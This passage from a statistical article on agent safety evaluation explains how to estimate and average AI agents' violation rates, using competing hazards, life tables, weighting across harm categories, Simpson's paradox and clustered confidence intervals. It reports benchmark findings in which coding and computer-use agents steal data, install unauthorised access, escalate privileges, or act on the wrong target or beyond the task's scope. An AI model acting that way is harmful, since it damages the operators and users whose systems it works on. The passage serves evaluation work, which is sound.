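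To separate the two causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of agents' memories at different points and tested each copy on the same requests. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent responded safely without its memory and the unsafe content could have come from that memory. The rate of these violations tended to rise as memories grew. An evaluator who clears an agent's memory before every task may therefore underestimate the risk for a company that lets memory accumulate for months.

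### Competing endings

In the *SafetyDrift* model, every agent commits a violation if it runs for long enough, because risk levels never fall and the model has no state for finishing the task. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop. An agent that succeeds at step 4, for example, cannot commit a violation at step 5.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) treats success, a safe stop and a violation as competing endings of an episode. In a safe stop, the agent gives up or hands the task to a person without causing harm. If none of these happens within the step budget, the evaluator cuts the episode off while it is still running.

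Let $e_t$, $s_t$ and $g_t$ be the probabilities that an episode still running at step $t$ ends there in a violation, success or a safe stop, and let $h_t$ now stand for their sum, $e_t+s_t+g_t$. The probability that an episode is still running when it reaches step $t$ is:

$$R_t = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{t-1})$$

Every episode is running at the first step, so $R_1 = 1$. The *cumulative incidence*, which is the probability of a violation within a budget of $K$ steps, is then:

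$$F_E(K) = e_1R_1 + e_2R_2 + \cdots + e_KR_K$$

Each term is the probability of a violation at exactly that step. If the hazards are constant, the formula simplifies to:

$$F_E(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right]$$

The table applies this to a budget of 10 steps, with no safe stops.

| Violation hazard | Success hazard | Violation | Success | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.7% |
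| 10% | 10% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 10.7% |

In both rows, a violation is as likely as success at every step, so without a step budget half of all episodes would end in a violation and half in success. The results differ because most episodes in the first row are unfinished after 10 steps. The original conversion formula would give 9.6% for the first row and 65.1% for the second. The second figure is much too high because the formula doesn't account for episodes that have already succeeded.

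A greater tendency to stop also lowers the probability of a violation. If the agent in the second row also had a 10% chance per step of stopping safely, its probability of a violation would fall from 44.6% to 32.4%, even though its violation hazard would stay at 10%.

Bouke also splits the violation hazard into the probability that the agent attempts a violation and the probability that the attempt succeeds. An agent that attempts a violation at 10% of steps, behind a filter that blocks nine out of ten attempts, has a hazard of 1%. So does an agent that attempts one at 1% of steps with no filter. An evaluator can distinguish the two agents only if the log includes blocked attempts.

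In this model a violation ends the episode, whereas real agents often continue afterwards. This doesn't change the per-episode rate, because the evaluator can read each log only up to its first violation. But if an agent commits a violation and then completes the task, the episode counts only as a violation, so the success column leaves out some completed tasks.

### A life table

An evaluator can estimate these probabilities with a *life table*, which shows how many episodes are still running at each step and how the others ended. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a limit of five steps each.

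| Step | Running at start | First violation | Success | Safe stop | Violation hazard | Violations so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 16 | 5 | 10% | 11% |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 40 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 15% | 23% |
| 5 | 24 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 25% | 29% |

Twelve episodes are still running when the budget runs out. The violation hazard at each step is the number of first violations divided by the number of episodes running at the start of that step. The last column is the cumulative incidence. At step 3, for example, 60% of episodes are still running and 10% of those end in a violation, which adds six percentage points to the cumulative incidence.

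The hazard rises from 10% at step 3 to 25% at step 5, because steps 3, 4 and 5 have the same number of violations but fewer episodes remain at each step. A simple count of violations would miss this rise. The agent's behavior may become less safe as an episode goes on, or the tasks still unfinished at step 5 may have been riskier from the start.

Applying the chain rule for a single kind of ending to this table would overstate the violation probability. Multiplying the chances of avoiding a violation at each step implies a probability of 49%, but the actual figure is 29%. The 49% is the share of episodes that would contain a violation if none could end in success or a safe stop, and if the episodes that would have ended that way faced the same hazards as the ones that continued. Bogdanov and colleagues did not face this problem, because an agent in their experiment could end an episode early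 only by taking the reward.

Dropping the 12 unfinished episodes is also a mistake, because all 12 had avoided a violation for five steps and excluding them would raise the rate from 29% to 33%. Counting them as failed tasks would not affect the violation rate, but it would hide that some might have succeeded, or committed a violation, with more time.

Sometimes a log breaks off before the budget runs out. Suppose a server outage cuts off 20 of the 60 running episodes just before step 3, and four of the remaining 40 commit a violation at that step. Dividing four by the original 100 would add only four percentage points to the rate. The *Aalen–Johansen estimator*, a standard method for competing endings, instead applies the 10% hazard among the remaining episodes to the 60% that would have reached step 3 without the outage, and adds six points, as before. This works only if the interruption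 was unrelated to the agent's behaviour, so it would fail if the agent had caused the outage or a supervisor had stopped the episodes that looked dangerous.

### Changing the step budget

The life table gives a violation rate of 17% for a budget of three steps and 29% for a budget of five. It cannot give a rate for ten steps, because nobody knows what the 12 unfinished episodes would have done. The rate would be 29% if none of them later committed a violation and 41% if all of them did. Assuming the 25% hazard at step 5 continues would give a more precise answer, but the hazard has already changed several times.

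If an evaluator is willing to assume constant hazards, the competing-hazards formula also gives the largest budget that keeps the risk below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$:

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon h/e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean the result is rounded down. With violation and success hazards of 1% each and a limit of 5%, the largest budget is five steps. If the limit is at least $e/h$, which is 50% in this example, every budget stays within it.

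An evaluator can reasonably read the result for a smaller budget from the earlier rows of the table if the agent does not know its budget. But an agent that knows it has only three steps may behave differently from the start, for example by skipping a request for approval to save time. The 17% in the table describes the first three steps of an agent with a budget of five, and may not apply to one with a budget of three. Evaluators therefore need to state both the budget and whether the agent knew it. In Bouke's audit, 90 of the 102 evaluations did not make this clear.

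## Averaging across harm categories and tasks

Safety tests usually cover several kinds of harm, such as leaking data, deleting files and making unauthorised payments. An evaluator who wants one harm rate for the whole test has to average the rates for these categories. The result depends on how much weight each category gets, so changing the weights can change which agent looks safer.

### Micro, macro and weighted averages

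Suppose a test has $K$ categories of harm. Category $k$ has $n_k$ cases, each with one opportunity for a violation, and the agent commits $v_k$ violations in them, so its rate in that category is $r_k = v_k/n_k$. The *micro average* pools all the cases, while the *macro average* is the mean of the category rates:

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k} \qquad\qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

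Both are examples of a *weighted average*, in which the weights $w_k$ add up to 1:

$$\text{weighted average} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k$$

The micro average weights each category by its share of the cases, and the macro average weights each of the $K$ categories by $1/K$. An evaluator who pools the cases has therefore also chosen weights.

Suppose agents C and D both face the same 900 data-leak cases and 100 destructive-action cases.

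| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 18/900 = 2% | 54/900 = 6% |
| Destructive actions | 30/100 = 30% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Micro average | 48/1,000 = 4.8% | 64/1,000 = 6.4% |
| Macro average | 16% | 8% |

C looks safer on the micro average because it is better at avoiding leaks, which make up 90% of the cases. The macro average raises the weight of destructive actions from 10% to 50%, and D looks safer there because it is better at avoiding them. If destructive actions have weight $w$, C's average is $2\% + 28\%\times w$ and D's is $6\% + 4\%\times w$. These are equal when $w$ is one sixth, and D looks safer at any higher weight.

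The gap between the two averages depends on whether large categories have higher or lower rates than small ones. If $\bar{n}$ is the mean number of cases per category, then:

$$\text{micro} - \text{macro} = \frac{\text{Cov}(n_k, r_k)}{\bar{n}}$$

The covariance is zero if all categories are the same size. Xu and colleagues used the same 36 routes at each of three difficulty levels in their driving-and-delivery simulation, so averaging the three levels gives the same result as pooling the episodes. The evaluator still chose the weights by running as many hard routes as easy ones.

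Whether rates are averaged over all tasks (micro) or over category means (macro) often makes little difference. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents on 2,653 harmful tasks in ten categories. Claude Code, running Qwen3-Coder, behaved harmfully in 73.63% of all cases, and the mean of its ten category rates is 72.1%. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 40 genomic models, has 100 tasks in 13 categories, the largest with 30 tasks. Its micro and macro averages rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

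However, a high correlation across many models can hide reversals between particular pairs. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares safety judges on six benchmarks with between 289 and 2,653 trajectories each. Its overall score is the plain mean of the six F1 scores, which keeps the largest benchmark from dominating. Its software also records a pooled F1, calculated from the combined counts, as a diagnostic.

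When the six scores are weighted equally, the model GLM-5.1 averages 81.06 and the specialised judge AgentDoG-4B averages 79.69. Weighting the scores by number of trajectories puts AgentDoG-4B ahead, 84.3 to 82.4. *AgentHazard*, where AgentDoG-4B did much better, contains 36% of the trajectories but gets only a sixth of the weight in the equally weighted average.

Equal weighting does not fix weaknesses in the individual scores. The *AgentHazard* set contains no safe trajectories, so a judge cannot lose points on it for false alarms. Based on the published counts, a judge that flagged every trajectory in all six benchmarks would score 79.8 overall, slightly higher than AgentDoG-4B.

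Pooling several agents raises the same issue. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested five combinations of model and agent software on operations work, such as deleting old code branches and rolling back releases. For each of 69 tasks, they wrote 32 versions of the instructions, some deliberately vague. As the user's intention became less clear, the pooled share of runs in which the agent acted fell from 72.3% to 58.5%.

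These figures weight every run equally, and Ji and colleagues note that they are skewed towards one combination, OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4. If the five combinations are weighted equally instead, the fall is from 66.0% to 49.1%. The published percentages imply that OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 supplied about 44% of all runs, assuming the other four combinations had equal numbers. The pooled figures therefore describe this set of runs better than they describe a typical agent.

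The study's headline violation rate should also be reported with its denominator. The abstract says that the agent acted on the wrong target or went beyond the scope of the task in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but the main text shows that this range counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 has the highest rate across all runs but is tied for the lowest among runs in which the agent acted, because it acted far more often than the others.

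### Simpson's paradox

C and D faced a fixed set of cases, but in a full episode, the agent's own choices affect how many opportunities it meets in each category. Suppose agents E and F attempt the same tasks and each meet 2,000 opportunities, split differently across the categories.

| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 10/1,000 = 1% | 38/1,900 = 2% |
| Destructive actions | 200/1,000 = 20% | 25/100 = 25% |
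| Pooled | 210/2,000 = 10.5% | 63/2,000 = 3.15% |

F has a higher violation rate than E in both categories, but a much lower pooled rate. This is *Simpson's paradox*, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes as a relationship that reverses when the population is divided into groups. Here it occurs because destructive actions, the riskier category for both agents, make up half of E's opportunities but only 5% of F's.

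An evaluator can remove the paradox by *standardising*, which means applying the same category weights to both agents. The evaluator can choose any common mix of opportunities.

| Common mix of leaks and destructive actions | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50%, as for E | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| 72.5% and 27.5%, as for both agents combined | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% and 5%, as for F | 1.95% | 3.15% |

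E has the lower rate in every row because it does better in both categories and the weights are the same for both agents. Standardising cannot settle the comparison of C and D in the same way, because each is better in one category.

Whether standardising is appropriate depends on why the mixes differ. F may meet few destructive opportunities because it archives old files instead of deleting them. That would be a real safety advantage, and standardising would remove it from the pooled rate. But if F gives up before the riskier steps, its low pooled rate is not a sign of safety. In either case, the pooled rates correctly describe what happened. A company that used both agents would have had 210 violations from E and 63 from F.

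Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, found the paradox in real data on AI agents, though the data measured work quality rather than safety. They studied 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents. Across all five agents, project maintainers merged 53.8% of the requests that credited a co-author and 79.8% of the others, which suggests that human involvement lowered the chance of a merge. But four of the five agents had a higher merge rate with a co-author.

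| Agent | Share of all requests | Requests with a co-author | Merged with a co-author | Merged without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 14.4% | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

Codex had a high merge rate, and it dominates the group without a co-author because it rarely credited one. Standardising both groups to the overall mix of agents gives merge rates of about 70% with a co-author and 61% without. These figures are uncertain because about 65% of the weight in the co-authored group comes from some 260 Codex requests.

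Standardising by agent also doesn't remove other differences. When Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same repository, Devin's advantage from co-authorship fell from 33.5 percentage points to 1.6. Copilot's was still 36.2 points, but it fell to 4.8 when they included only requests with more than one commit (saved change). Many of Copilot's requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts. The last comparison had only 38 requests without a co-author, so a moderate effect remains possible.

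Harm categories can hide similar differences. A category called "destructive actions" might include both deleting a temporary file and wiping a company's database. If E encounters more cases of the second kind than F does, their rates within the category are not comparable either. Finer categories help, but leave fewer cases in each.

A difference in mix can also shrink the gap between two pooled rates without reversing it. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent. With OpenCode, 36.8% of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer on one benchmark contained repetitive cycles, compared with 39.4% with ZeroClaw. OpenCode's rate was also lower within each of the three models tested, but its wrong answers came from the models in different proportions than ZeroClaw's, which narrowed the pooled gap.

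The mix of tasks can affect an overall rate more than the choice of agent does. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), maintainers accepted 84.0% of pull requests for routine chores and 55.4% of those meant to improve performance. This gap of 29 percentage points is larger than the differences between agents within most types of task. Comparing one agent's rate on chores with another's on harder work would therefore reveal little about the agents.

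Missing results can change the mix of tasks being averaged even when every agent starts with the same ones. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) tests whether models can find the step at which a failure began, using trajectories from several sources. The median length ranges from 51 steps in one source to 257.5 in another, so a wrong guess can be much further off in some sources. Models also differ in which trajectories they fail to give a valid answer for. The benchmark therefore averages the errors within each source and weights the sources by their original shares. Otherwise, a model could lower its average error by giving no valid answers on the longest trajectories. It could still benefit by skipping difficult trajectories within a source, but the benchmark's accuracy measures count those missing answers as wrong.

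### Episodes of different lengths

Averaging steps within episodes involves the same choice as averaging cases within categories. The per-step rate is a ratio of totals, which gives every step equal weight. An evaluator could instead calculate a rate for each episode and average those rates, which gives every episode equal weight:

$$\text{mean of episode ratios} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{V_i}{T_i}$$

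For agents A and B, the ratio of totals equals the mean of the episode ratios, at 2% for A and 1% for B, because all of A's episodes have the same length and so do all of B's. The two measures differ when an episode's length is related to its risk. Suppose an agent has 90 episodes of 10 steps, with violations at 1% of steps, and 10 episodes of 100 steps, with violations at 5%. It commits 59 violations in 1,900 steps, so the ratio of totals is 3.1%. The mean of the episode ratios is only 1.4%, because 90% of the episodes are short and relatively safe.

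Statisticians call this *informative cluster size*. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as the teeth of one patient or the steps of one episode, and its size is informative if it is related to the outcome. For example, gum disease can cause tooth loss, so patients who have it may have fewer teeth to examine. If the goal is to describe the typical patient, an average over all teeth then gives these patients too little weight.

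*Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* distinguishes inference about all members from inference about "a typical member of a typical cluster". In agent logs, the clusters are episodes and the members are steps. The ratio of totals is the chance of a violation at a step drawn at random from all the logs. The mean of the episode ratios is the chance of a violation if the evaluator first draws an episode at random and then a step from it. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* describes how to estimate the typical-member quantity with weighted equations and the all-member quantity with the same equations unweighted.

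The ratio of total violations to total steps suits someone who has to read the logs, and the mean of the episode ratios suits someone interested in the agent's behaviour on an ordinary task. But the mean can mislead when violations shorten episodes. Suppose a supervisor stops the agent as soon as it breaks a rule. In 90 episodes it works for 50 steps without a violation, and in the other 10 it breaks a rule at step 2. The ratio of totals is 10/4,520, or 0.2%, while the mean of the episode ratios is 5%, because stopping the agent at step 2 gives each short episode a rate of 50%. The per-episode rate, which is the share of episodes with a violation, is 10% and avoids this problem.

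Informative cluster size can also change the apparent benefit of a safeguard. In the example with 90 short and 10 long episodes, suppose a safeguard halves the violation rate in short episodes and does nothing in long ones. The safeguard lowers the ratio of totals by about 8% but the mean of the episode ratios by 32%. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* distinguishes this case, where the treatment effect depends on cluster size, from the case where only the underlying risk depends on it.

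In a cluster randomised trial, whole hospitals or schools receive one treatment or another. Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026), in *CRT-Estimands Framework*, ask medical researchers running such trials to state which average they mean by specifying how they weight individuals and clusters, for example by giving each patient or each hospital equal weight.

There is no formal test for whether cluster size is informative. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, a study of the TRIGGER trial of blood transfusion, recommends calculating both averages and comparing them. For some outcomes, the two averages differed by more than 10%, and in each of these the effect was smaller when hospitals had equal weight. An evaluator of agents can make the same comparison with almost no extra work, because both averages come from the same logs.

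A large gap between the share across all steps and the average share per trajectory can mean that a few long episodes dominate a result. Zhou and colleagues labelled the steps in 75 wrong answers by one agent and found that tool use made up 61.0% of all steps, but only 1.3% when they calculated the share in each trajectory and then averaged. All of the tool-use steps came from a single trajectory, which must have had more steps than the other 74 combined.

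A "macro" average can give equal weight to episodes, harm categories or whole benchmarks, so readers have to check which one is meant. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls the average over all steps "micro" and the average that weights trajectories equally "macro", and notes that the macro average is more common in its field. *SCOPE* (2026), which covers the detection of faulty steps, also calculates its macro score from one score per trajectory. Neither macro average weights harm categories equally.

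### Small and overlapping categories

The macro average is sensitive to results in small categories. In the comparison of C and D, one more destructive action adds 0.5 percentage points to an agent's macro average, while one more leak adds less than 0.06. A few lucky or unlucky cases in a small category can therefore decide the ranking. The best remedy is to run more cases in that category, which doesn't change the category's weight in the average.

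The macro average also depends on how the evaluator divides up the categories. Suppose the evaluator splits data leaks into separate categories for email, chat, file sharing and so on, and each agent's rate is the same in all of them. With five leak categories, C and D tie at 6.7%. With six, C's macro average is 6.0% and D's is 6.6%, so C now looks safer, although neither agent's behaviour has changed. Splitting the leak category has reduced the weight of destructive actions from a half to a seventh. Evaluators should therefore fix the categories before they see the results.

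Some categories may have no usable cases. If agent E never has an opportunity to make a payment, it has no violation rate for payments. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark for security filters, leaves undefined scores out of its macro average. This is reasonable when the same categories are missing for every agent. But if E's average covers four categories and F's covers five, the evaluator should compare them on the four they share. *Gate AI* also reports the micro average, and treats a large gap between the two averages as a reason to examine the individual data sources.

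A single case can belong to several categories. Suppose an agent copies customer records to an outside server and then deletes the originals, which is both a leak and a destructive action. In a test of 100 episodes, 10 contain only a leak, 5 contain only a destructive action and 5 contain both. An evaluator could count the last five in three ways:

| Rule for episodes with both | Leaks | Destructive actions | Total |
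|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the main harm, here the leak | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Count both harms | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Count half in each category | 12.5 | 7.5 | 20 |

When an episode contains two categories of harm, counting it in both gives the correct rate for each category, but the category rates add up to 25%, while the per-episode rate is 20%. Counting it as half an episode in each category makes the total correct but understates how often each harm occurs.

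*ATBench* avoids double counting by giving each unsafe trajectory one main label each for the source of the risk, how the agent failed, and the harm. This keeps the breakdown by category stable, but a harm that usually accompanies a more prominent one will look rarer than it is. In the example, counting only the main harm misses half of the destructive actions.

### Choosing the weights

The micro average is the natural choice when the cases are a representative sample of the agent's work, because it then estimates how often violations will occur in use. It also counts each case equally, so no small category has an outsized influence. But few safety tests are representative samples. *AgentHazard* has uneven categories by design, because some combinations of harm and attack method produced more realistic and usable test cases than others. In such a test, the micro average partly reflects how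 easy it was to write cases for each category.

The macro average gives each harm category equal weight, however many tasks it happens to contain. It suits an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent is safe across a range of harms and has no reason to treat one as more important. But equal weights rarely match how often the harms occur or how serious they are.

An operator who knows how people will use the agent can weight the categories by expected use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does this for chatbots, using past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments but excluded business accounts, programming agents and users who had not agreed to the use of their data, so its rates best represent the remaining traffic. Weights based on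 past use may also become outdated if people give a new agent different work.

Weighting by use alone treats a leaked phone number and a deleted database as equally bad. If $u_k$ is category $k$'s share of the opportunities in actual use and $s_k$ is the harm done by one violation, the expected harm per opportunity is:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k s_k r_k$$

Suppose 98% of a company's opportunities involve possible leaks and 2% involve possible destructive actions. Weighting by use alone gives C a violation rate of 2.6% and D a rate of 6.1%. If a leak causes 1 unit of harm and a destructive action causes $s$ units, C's expected harm is $0.0196 + 0.006s$ and D's is $0.0588 + 0.002s$. D is safer if a destructive action is more than 9.8 times as harmful as a leak. The company may find it easier to decide whether the ratio is above or below ten than to agree on an exact value.

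*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses severity weights but keeps three types of violation separate: ordinary tool use, access to resources and the flow of information. An operator can then see which type accounts for the penalty. This matters because agents with similar averages can fail in different ways. On *AgentHazard*, for example, two models ran in the same agent software, OpenClaw:

| | Kimi-K2 | GLM-4.6 |
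|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | 80.0% | 68.7% |
| Installing lasting unauthorised access | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Exhausting computing resources | 65.0% | 81.0% |
| All ten categories, pooled | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Mean harmfulness score, from 0 to 10 | 5.82 | 6.15 |

The pooled rates are almost equal, but a company worried about stolen data would prefer GLM-4.6, and one worried about hidden access would prefer Kimi-K2. GLM-4.6 also has the higher harmfulness score, although its pooled rate is slightly lower.

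Averaging safety with other qualities can hide even more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures four aspects of an agent's reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Its overall score is the mean of the first three. The paper leaves out safety because violations are rare but potentially catastrophic, and an agent that caused severe harm in 1% of tasks could still have a good average.

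Averaging safety with other aspects can raise an agent's overall score even when the agent commits severe violations. The paper's safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on the worst violation in the task. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three aspects, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85.

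An agent with a violation of the lowest severity in 4% of tasks would also score 0.99 for safety, although many companies would much prefer this agent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so strong results elsewhere cannot make up for a decline in safety. An evaluator can do the same within a safety test by setting a separate limit for each serious category. If the limit for destructive actions were 15%, D would pass and C would fail, whichever average the evaluator used for the overall rate.

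## Confidence intervals and rare violations

If agent B attempted another 100 tasks of the same kind, it would probably not break a rule in exactly 40 of them. A *confidence interval* shows how far a measured rate might be from the true rate through chance alone. If an evaluator calculates 95% intervals correctly, about 95% of them will contain the true rate.

For a rate $\hat{p}$ based on $n$ independent yes/no observations, the usual 95% interval is:

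$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

SE is the *standard error*. With 100 episodes each, the interval for the per-episode rate runs from 12% to 28% for A and from 30% to 50% for B. The calculation is reasonable for per-episode rates because each episode is a different task, but it fails for per-step rates because steps in the same episode are not independent.

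### Steps in the same episode

The steps in an episode share a task, a set of files and any misunderstandings the agent has. An agent that misreads a rule at step 5 will probably misread it again at step 30, so the second violation provides little new information about how often the agent misreads rules. Hazards that depend on earlier steps and judge errors that cluster in the same episode also make labels within an episode correlated. In the extreme case where all 50 steps of an episode always had the same label, 100 episodes would provide only 100 independent observations, not 5,000.

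The *design effect* measures how much this clustering increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For episodes of $m$ steps:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)r$$

Here $r$ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in step labels that comes from differences between episodes. With 50 steps per episode and $r = 0.1$, the design effect is 5.9. The 5,000 steps in 100 episodes then carry as much information as about 850 independent steps, and the correct interval is about 2.4 times ($\sqrt{5.9}$) as wide as the one from the usual formula.

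Making a long episode longer adds little information about the violation rate. At a within-episode correlation of $r = 0.1$, an episode of 50 steps gives about as much information as 8.5 independent steps, and one of 500 steps as much as 9.8. The limit for an episode of any length is $1/r$, or 10. Asking a judge the same question repeatedly is limited in the same way. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, ten ratings of one item by the same language model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

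When episodes differ in length, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests using the average length for $m$. For agents, this can make the design effect far too low. If 90 episodes have 10 steps and 10 have 100, the average is 19 steps, which gives a design effect of 2.8 at $r = 0.1$. The correct value is 6.6, because more than half of the steps are in the long episodes.

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) tested whether 66 turn-level measures were associated with labels for manipulative behaviour in 202 conversations between people and chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of turns. When the analysis treated turns as independent, 81 associations were statistically significant. After correction for dependence between turns, 47 remained significant, a drop of 42%. In a separate set of 50 conversations, 57% of the findings that had passed the correction replicated, compared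 with 30% of those that had not. The correction therefore helped to identify reliable findings, but a finding that failed it could still be real.

The 42% comes from one collection with five German-speaking users and concerns associations, not harm rates. The problem is probably common, though. Schessl surveyed about 30 papers with turn-level statistics and found that 26 made no correction.

Schessl measures dependence by the correlation between one turn and the next, which is different from $r$. 5,000 steps carry as much information as about 4,100 independent steps if neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.1 that fades with distance, but only as much as 850 if every pair of steps in an episode has a correlation of 0.1. Evaluators who report a correlation should therefore say which kind it is.

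### Clustered standard errors and resampling

An evaluator does not need to estimate $r$ to get a correct interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought *clustered standard errors* from the social sciences to the evaluation of language models. For a per-step rate $\hat{p}$, with episodes as the clusters, the formula is:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(V_i-\hat{p}\,T_i)^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i}$$

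The term in brackets is the number of violations in episode $i$ minus the number expected from its length. If violations are concentrated in a few episodes, these differences are large, which increases the standard error.

For agent B, the usual formula gives an interval of 0.72% to 1.28% per step, and the clustered formula gives 0.74% to 1.26%. The two intervals are similar because B's violations are not clustered. If the same 50 violations came from five episodes with ten each, the usual interval would not change, because it depends only on the totals. The clustered interval would run from 0.15% to 1.85%, about three times as wide as the usual one.

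Miller found a similar range in real tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test. These are question-and-answer tests, so the ratios for agents may differ.

The other common remedy is a *cluster bootstrap*, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes:

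1. Draw 100 episodes at random from the 100 in the evaluation, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every step of each episode drawn, and calculate the rate from them.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the calculated rates.

A bootstrap that resamples whole episodes keeps the dependence between their steps, which resampling single steps would lose. It also works for rates with no simple standard error, such as violations per completed task. It takes little computing time, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for it.

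### Which level to resample

If the evaluator runs each task several times, the episodes are not independent, because a task that leads the agent toward a violation in one run will probably do so in others. The evaluator should then resample tasks and keep all the runs of each task drawn.

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, resampled tasks to compute confidence intervals for agents that attempted 15 tasks five times each. They report that intervals were typically about 1.5 times narrower when computed from individual attempts instead. One model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 77.3% of its 75 attempts. Resampling tasks gave an interval of 57% to 93%, whereas treating the attempts as independent would give about 67% to 85%.

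Benchmarks can have more levels than this. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built a test with 15 phone apps. Each app has many task templates, each template comes in versions with different data and starting screens, and the agent attempts each version several times. In a simulation based on their results, they checked how often a 95% interval contained the true success rate:

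| Levels resampled | Intervals containing the true rate |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and versions | 56% |
| Runs, versions and task templates | 95% |

D'Oro and colleagues chose the 15 apps deliberately, so they did not resample them. Their intervals therefore describe performance on those apps, not on phone apps in general.

The right level of resampling depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. A company whose agent will do the same 20 jobs every month can resample only the runs within each job. A company that will give the agent new tasks needs to resample tasks, and should keep closely related ones together. *FinalityBench* (2026), a test of agents' financial decisions, contains pairs of tasks that are two versions of one situation. It treats its 14,445 episodes as 276 independent units.

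If the right level for resampling is unclear, the evaluator can try several. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) had 27,000 trials from 704 videos of 352 actors. Resampling videos captured nearly all the dependence, and resampling actors only made the intervals wider. Schessl's study resampled whole conversations, but if each user's conversations resemble one another, even the corrected results are less certain than they appear. The study had only five users, too few to resample by user instead.

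### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Because A and B attempted the same 100 tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only B broke a rule on task $i$, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise. The mean $\bar{d}$ is the difference between their per-episode rates, 20 percentage points, and its standard error is:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar{d})^2}{N(N-1)}}$$

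Suppose both agents broke a rule on 15 of 100 tasks, A alone on 5 and B alone on 25. The paired 95% interval for the difference in their violation rates is 10 to 30 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to 8 to 32 points. Pairing narrows the interval because some tasks are risky for both agents, and comparing the agents task by task removes that shared variation. Miller recommends pairing wherever possible, since it requires no extra data.

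To compare two agents with repeated runs, the evaluator resamples tasks at random and includes both agents' runs on each one. This gives an interval for the difference between the agents, which is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because those can overlap even when the difference is clear. In *FinalityBench*, the interval for one safeguard's average monetary error ran from \$16 to \$48, but the safeguard still clearly beat every agent without it when they were compared on the same resampled tasks.

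### Few episodes

The usual interval relies on the *central limit theorem* (CLT): the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 cases, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

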